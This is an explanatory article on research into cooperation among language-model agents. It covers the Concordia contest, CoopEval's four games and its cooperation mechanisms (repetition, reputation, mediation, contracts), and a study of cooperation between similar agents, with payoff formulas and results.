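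Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They placed the tested agent among background agents that follow common human patterns, such as helping everyone, refusing to compromise, or cooperating only with those who cooperate. In "visitor" scenarios, the tested agent is in the minority and has to work out how the others behave. In "resident" scenarios, copies of it are in the majority, which tests whether they keep cooperating when outsiders are present.

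### A world told in words

Concordia is software for simulations that take place entirely in ordinary language. A language model called the Game Master tells each agent what it can observe. The agent replies with what it wants to do, and the Game Master decides what happens and tells the agents. Smith and colleagues used five kinds of situation:

- **Reality Show:** contestants talk, then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma.
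- **Pub Coordination:** friends with different favourite pubs choose where to go, and a pub may unexpectedly close.
- **Haggling:** merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- **Labor Collective Action:** workers can win higher wages if enough of them strike, but each can earn more in the meantime by working.
- **State Formation:** the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and need support at home.

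In one haggling run, an agent played Maeve, who was selling bruised apples. She said she had paid two coins for each apple and would take one and a half. The buyer offered one, Maeve asked for one and a quarter, and they eventually made a deal. A language model summarising the run praised Maeve's patience and cooperative intent. The conversation alone doesn't show whether this was a good deal, since Maeve may have sold at a loss or bluffed about the cost.

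Smith and colleagues designed most of the situations so that an agent can do well only by finding gains for both sides. They could therefore measure cooperation by individual return, which wouldn't work in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They also included some partners that offered no real chance to cooperate.

The results come from a contest in late 2024, in which 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the harness. The teams practised on public scenarios, and Smith and colleagues then tested the agents on 14 others with new places, times and partners.

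Points in a fruit market and points in a strike aren't comparable, so each raw score $x$ was rescaled using the lowest and highest scores possible in that scenario:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}.$$

The average was 0.426, so agents finished a little below the midpoint between the worst and best possible results. The score doesn't measure how often they cooperated.

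### What the contest found

Smith and colleagues ranked the agents by Elo, a chess rating system that rewards beating other entrants. The leader scored 1588, and a baseline called the rational agent scored 1477. On the usual Elo scale, the leader would be expected to beat the baseline in about 65% of comparisons. Only five agents scored significantly higher than the baseline in a separate statistical analysis.

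The five highest-rated agents and the baseline then played one another. The leader from the first round, which switched between several "expert" personalities, came last with 1433 points, below the baseline. The winner, which had placed fourth in the first round, looked for common ground among the other agents while keeping track of its own expected profit. Three other ranking methods also put it first, though they placed the first-round leader fourth instead of last. An agent that does best with one set of partners may therefore do poorly with another.

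Before the contest, Smith and colleagues labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled with persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that distinguished the best agents from the baseline. The weakest agents were bad at enforcing norms, which means recognising and discouraging uncooperative behaviour.

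These labels overlap too much to isolate each skill. Persuasion is listed for every kind of situation except Haggling, so some of its apparent effect may come from haggling being easier. Only Reality Show has the label for following conventions.

The evidence on generalization is also mixed. Several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the new ones, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to the practice set. But Gemma's output also strayed from its goals and was sometimes irrelevant, so a larger model in the same harnesses might have done better. The contest can't show how today's models would perform.

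### CoopEval's four games

Concordia's stories resemble real negotiations, but it can be hard to tell why an agent scored badly in one. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use short games with exact payoffs instead:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** two players have the payoffs in the table above.
- **Public goods:** each of three players has one point to keep or contribute. Contributions grow by half and everyone shares them equally, so a player gets back only half of each point it contributes.
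- **Traveler's dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both get that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so it pays to undercut.
- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

The six models that played were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues prompted them to maximise their own points, tested every combination of models three times and collected over 50,000 decisions.

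In a single round with no other arrangements, the newer models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated often, doing so about half the time in most games. It also had the lowest return of the six, averaging 0.72 points in the prisoner's dilemma, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects.

### Changing the game

CoopEval's main question is which changes to a game make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. It tests four kinds of mechanism.

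With repetition, the same players meet again and can see what happened in the last three rounds. After each round there is a probability $\delta = 0.8$ of another. Suppose both players cooperate until one defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect $2/(1-\delta)$ points in total, while one who defects now gets 3 points and then 1 per round. Cooperating is at least as good if

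$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

At $\delta = 0.8$, the totals are 10 points and 7.

With reputation, a player meets a new partner each round and sees that partner's recent history. In a fuller version, the player also sees the histories of the partner's earlier partners.

Mediation lets players delegate their choice to a mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 points by also delegating and at most 1 by acting alone.

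With a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose anyone who cooperates receives 2 points from the other player. The payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever B does. The contract only moves points between players, so it doesn't change their total in each cell.

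Each model designs and proposes a mediator or contract, the models vote, and the winning proposal goes into the game. A contract takes effect only if every model signs it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of mechanism can make cooperation stable among rational players, if, for repetition and reputation, further rounds are likely enough. It also remains stable for everyone to defect, so the proof doesn't predict what models will do.

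### Which mechanisms worked

In this table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are calculated from the paper's average payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
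| Reputation, basic | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best on average and were the only mechanism that worked well in the three-player game. Repetition did well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but recovered only about a third of the possible gain in the other two games.

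Reputation did poorly, and did worse when models saw more history. Models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that a contract states the new incentives outright, while a model has to interpret a history and guess what it predicts. Tewolde also warns that CoopEval compares particular versions of these mechanisms. Its reputation systems gave the models no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour, and another version might do better.

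Group welfare can be high even when one player does badly. In the public goods game with contracts, the group got 88% of the possible gain, but Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. That average is very uncertain (standard error 0.62). Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

The last column simulates a market in which users switch to models that earn more. If $x_m$ is model $m$'s share of the population and $f_m$ its average return against that population, each step changes its share to

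$$x_m' = \frac{x_m\,e^{0.1 f_m}}{\sum_j x_j\,e^{0.1 f_j}}.$$

After 1,000 steps, cooperation was almost complete under the three mechanisms tested this way and had nearly vanished with no mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues take this as a sign that the mechanisms are robust against strong models. But the simulation can only copy the same six models, while in a real market someone could build a new agent to exploit the others.

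### Partners who resemble each other

Two agents might also be able to cooperate in a single round if they think alike. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested this with nine models in the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage from 0% to 100%.

Six of the models always defected at 0% similarity. They had switched fully to cooperation by somewhere between 60% and 80%, and they always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of runs, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose partly at random at every level.

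Many of the models treated the percentage as the probability $b$ that the other agent would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. The expected returns are then

$$\text{cooperate: } 2b + 0(1-b) = 2b, \qquad \text{defect: } 1b + 1(1-b) = 1,$$

so cooperating is better when $b$ is above 50%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory accepts it because a player's own choice is evidence about what a similar partner will choose. Causal decision theory rejects it because the choice doesn't affect the partner, so defecting still gains a point whatever the partner does.

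The models often cooperated for bad reasons. When Kundu and colleagues told them that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored the score. Even those two sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. Three models also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

Kundu and colleagues then measured how similar the models actually were, using their answers to other benchmarks, and told the models their similarity scores before they played. With scores from tests of moral reasoning or personality, the models got about 72% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma. This was less than CoopEval found in the same game for mediation (83%) or repetition (77%). Kundu and colleagues' rough comparison places similarity just above mediation, but the mediation figure they use appears to be an average over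 four games.

### What the choices mean

Textbooks discuss the prisoner's dilemma at length, so a model may recall the standard answer instead of working it out. Tewolde and colleagues left the games' names out of the prompts and called the actions A0 and A1, but one of Gemini's answers still includes the sentence "This is a classic Prisoner's Dilemma."

The less familiar games are a better control. The newer models also defected in the traveler's dilemma and in this version of the trust game, which Tewolde and colleagues believe nobody had tried with AI agents before. They report that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma and suspect that its familiarity or simplicity helped. But across the five mechanisms in the table, the average is higher for the trust game (0.71) than for the prisoner's dilemma (0.64), so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

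The prompt's wording affects some models more than others. When Kundu and colleagues described partners by how different they were instead of how similar, Gemma 4 cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini hardly changed. Kundu and colleagues dropped an earlier prompt, which said only that the model was a certain percentage similar to its opponent, because models interpreted "similar" differently.

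It is also unclear what points mean to a model. A person who plays for money can spend it afterwards, but a model gets nothing from its points and pursues them because the prompt says to. Tewolde and colleagues defend this instruction by arguing that game theory assumes payoffs include everything a player cares about, and that the games wouldn't be dilemmas without this assumption. That is a fair reason, but defecting in a single-round game is then the correct way to follow the instruction. The result shows how models pursue an assigned goal, and is weak evidence that they are selfish when not told to be.

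Models do take the stated payoffs into account. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no real difference, as the formula for $b$ predicts. When Kundu and colleagues raised each player's gain from a partner's cooperation by 3 points, the break-even point in the formula fell from 50% to 20%, and most of the models tested began cooperating at lower similarity. These tests show that the models can reason about payoffs, but they don't show that the models would make the same choices with an owner's real money.

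### Do stronger models cooperate more?

In CoopEval, newer models cooperated less than GPT-4o when cooperating wasn't in their interest, and the two newer models without reasoning also defected. Tewolde cites two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which models built for reasoning cooperated less than others. The pattern in CoopEval mostly reversed when mechanisms made cooperation worthwhile. GPT-4o had the lowest average return under mediation (0.24) and under contracts (0.45). It sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice but then chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable".

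These results suggest that stronger models are better at finding the choice that earns them the most, whether or not it is cooperative. That doesn't explain o3's poor result in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, where agents lost nothing by helping.

Kundu and colleagues also varied how much one model, Gemini 3 Flash, reasoned before choosing. With little reasoning, it moved gradually from defecting to cooperating as similarity rose. With the most reasoning, it defected below 50% similarity and cooperated above that, matching the formula exactly.
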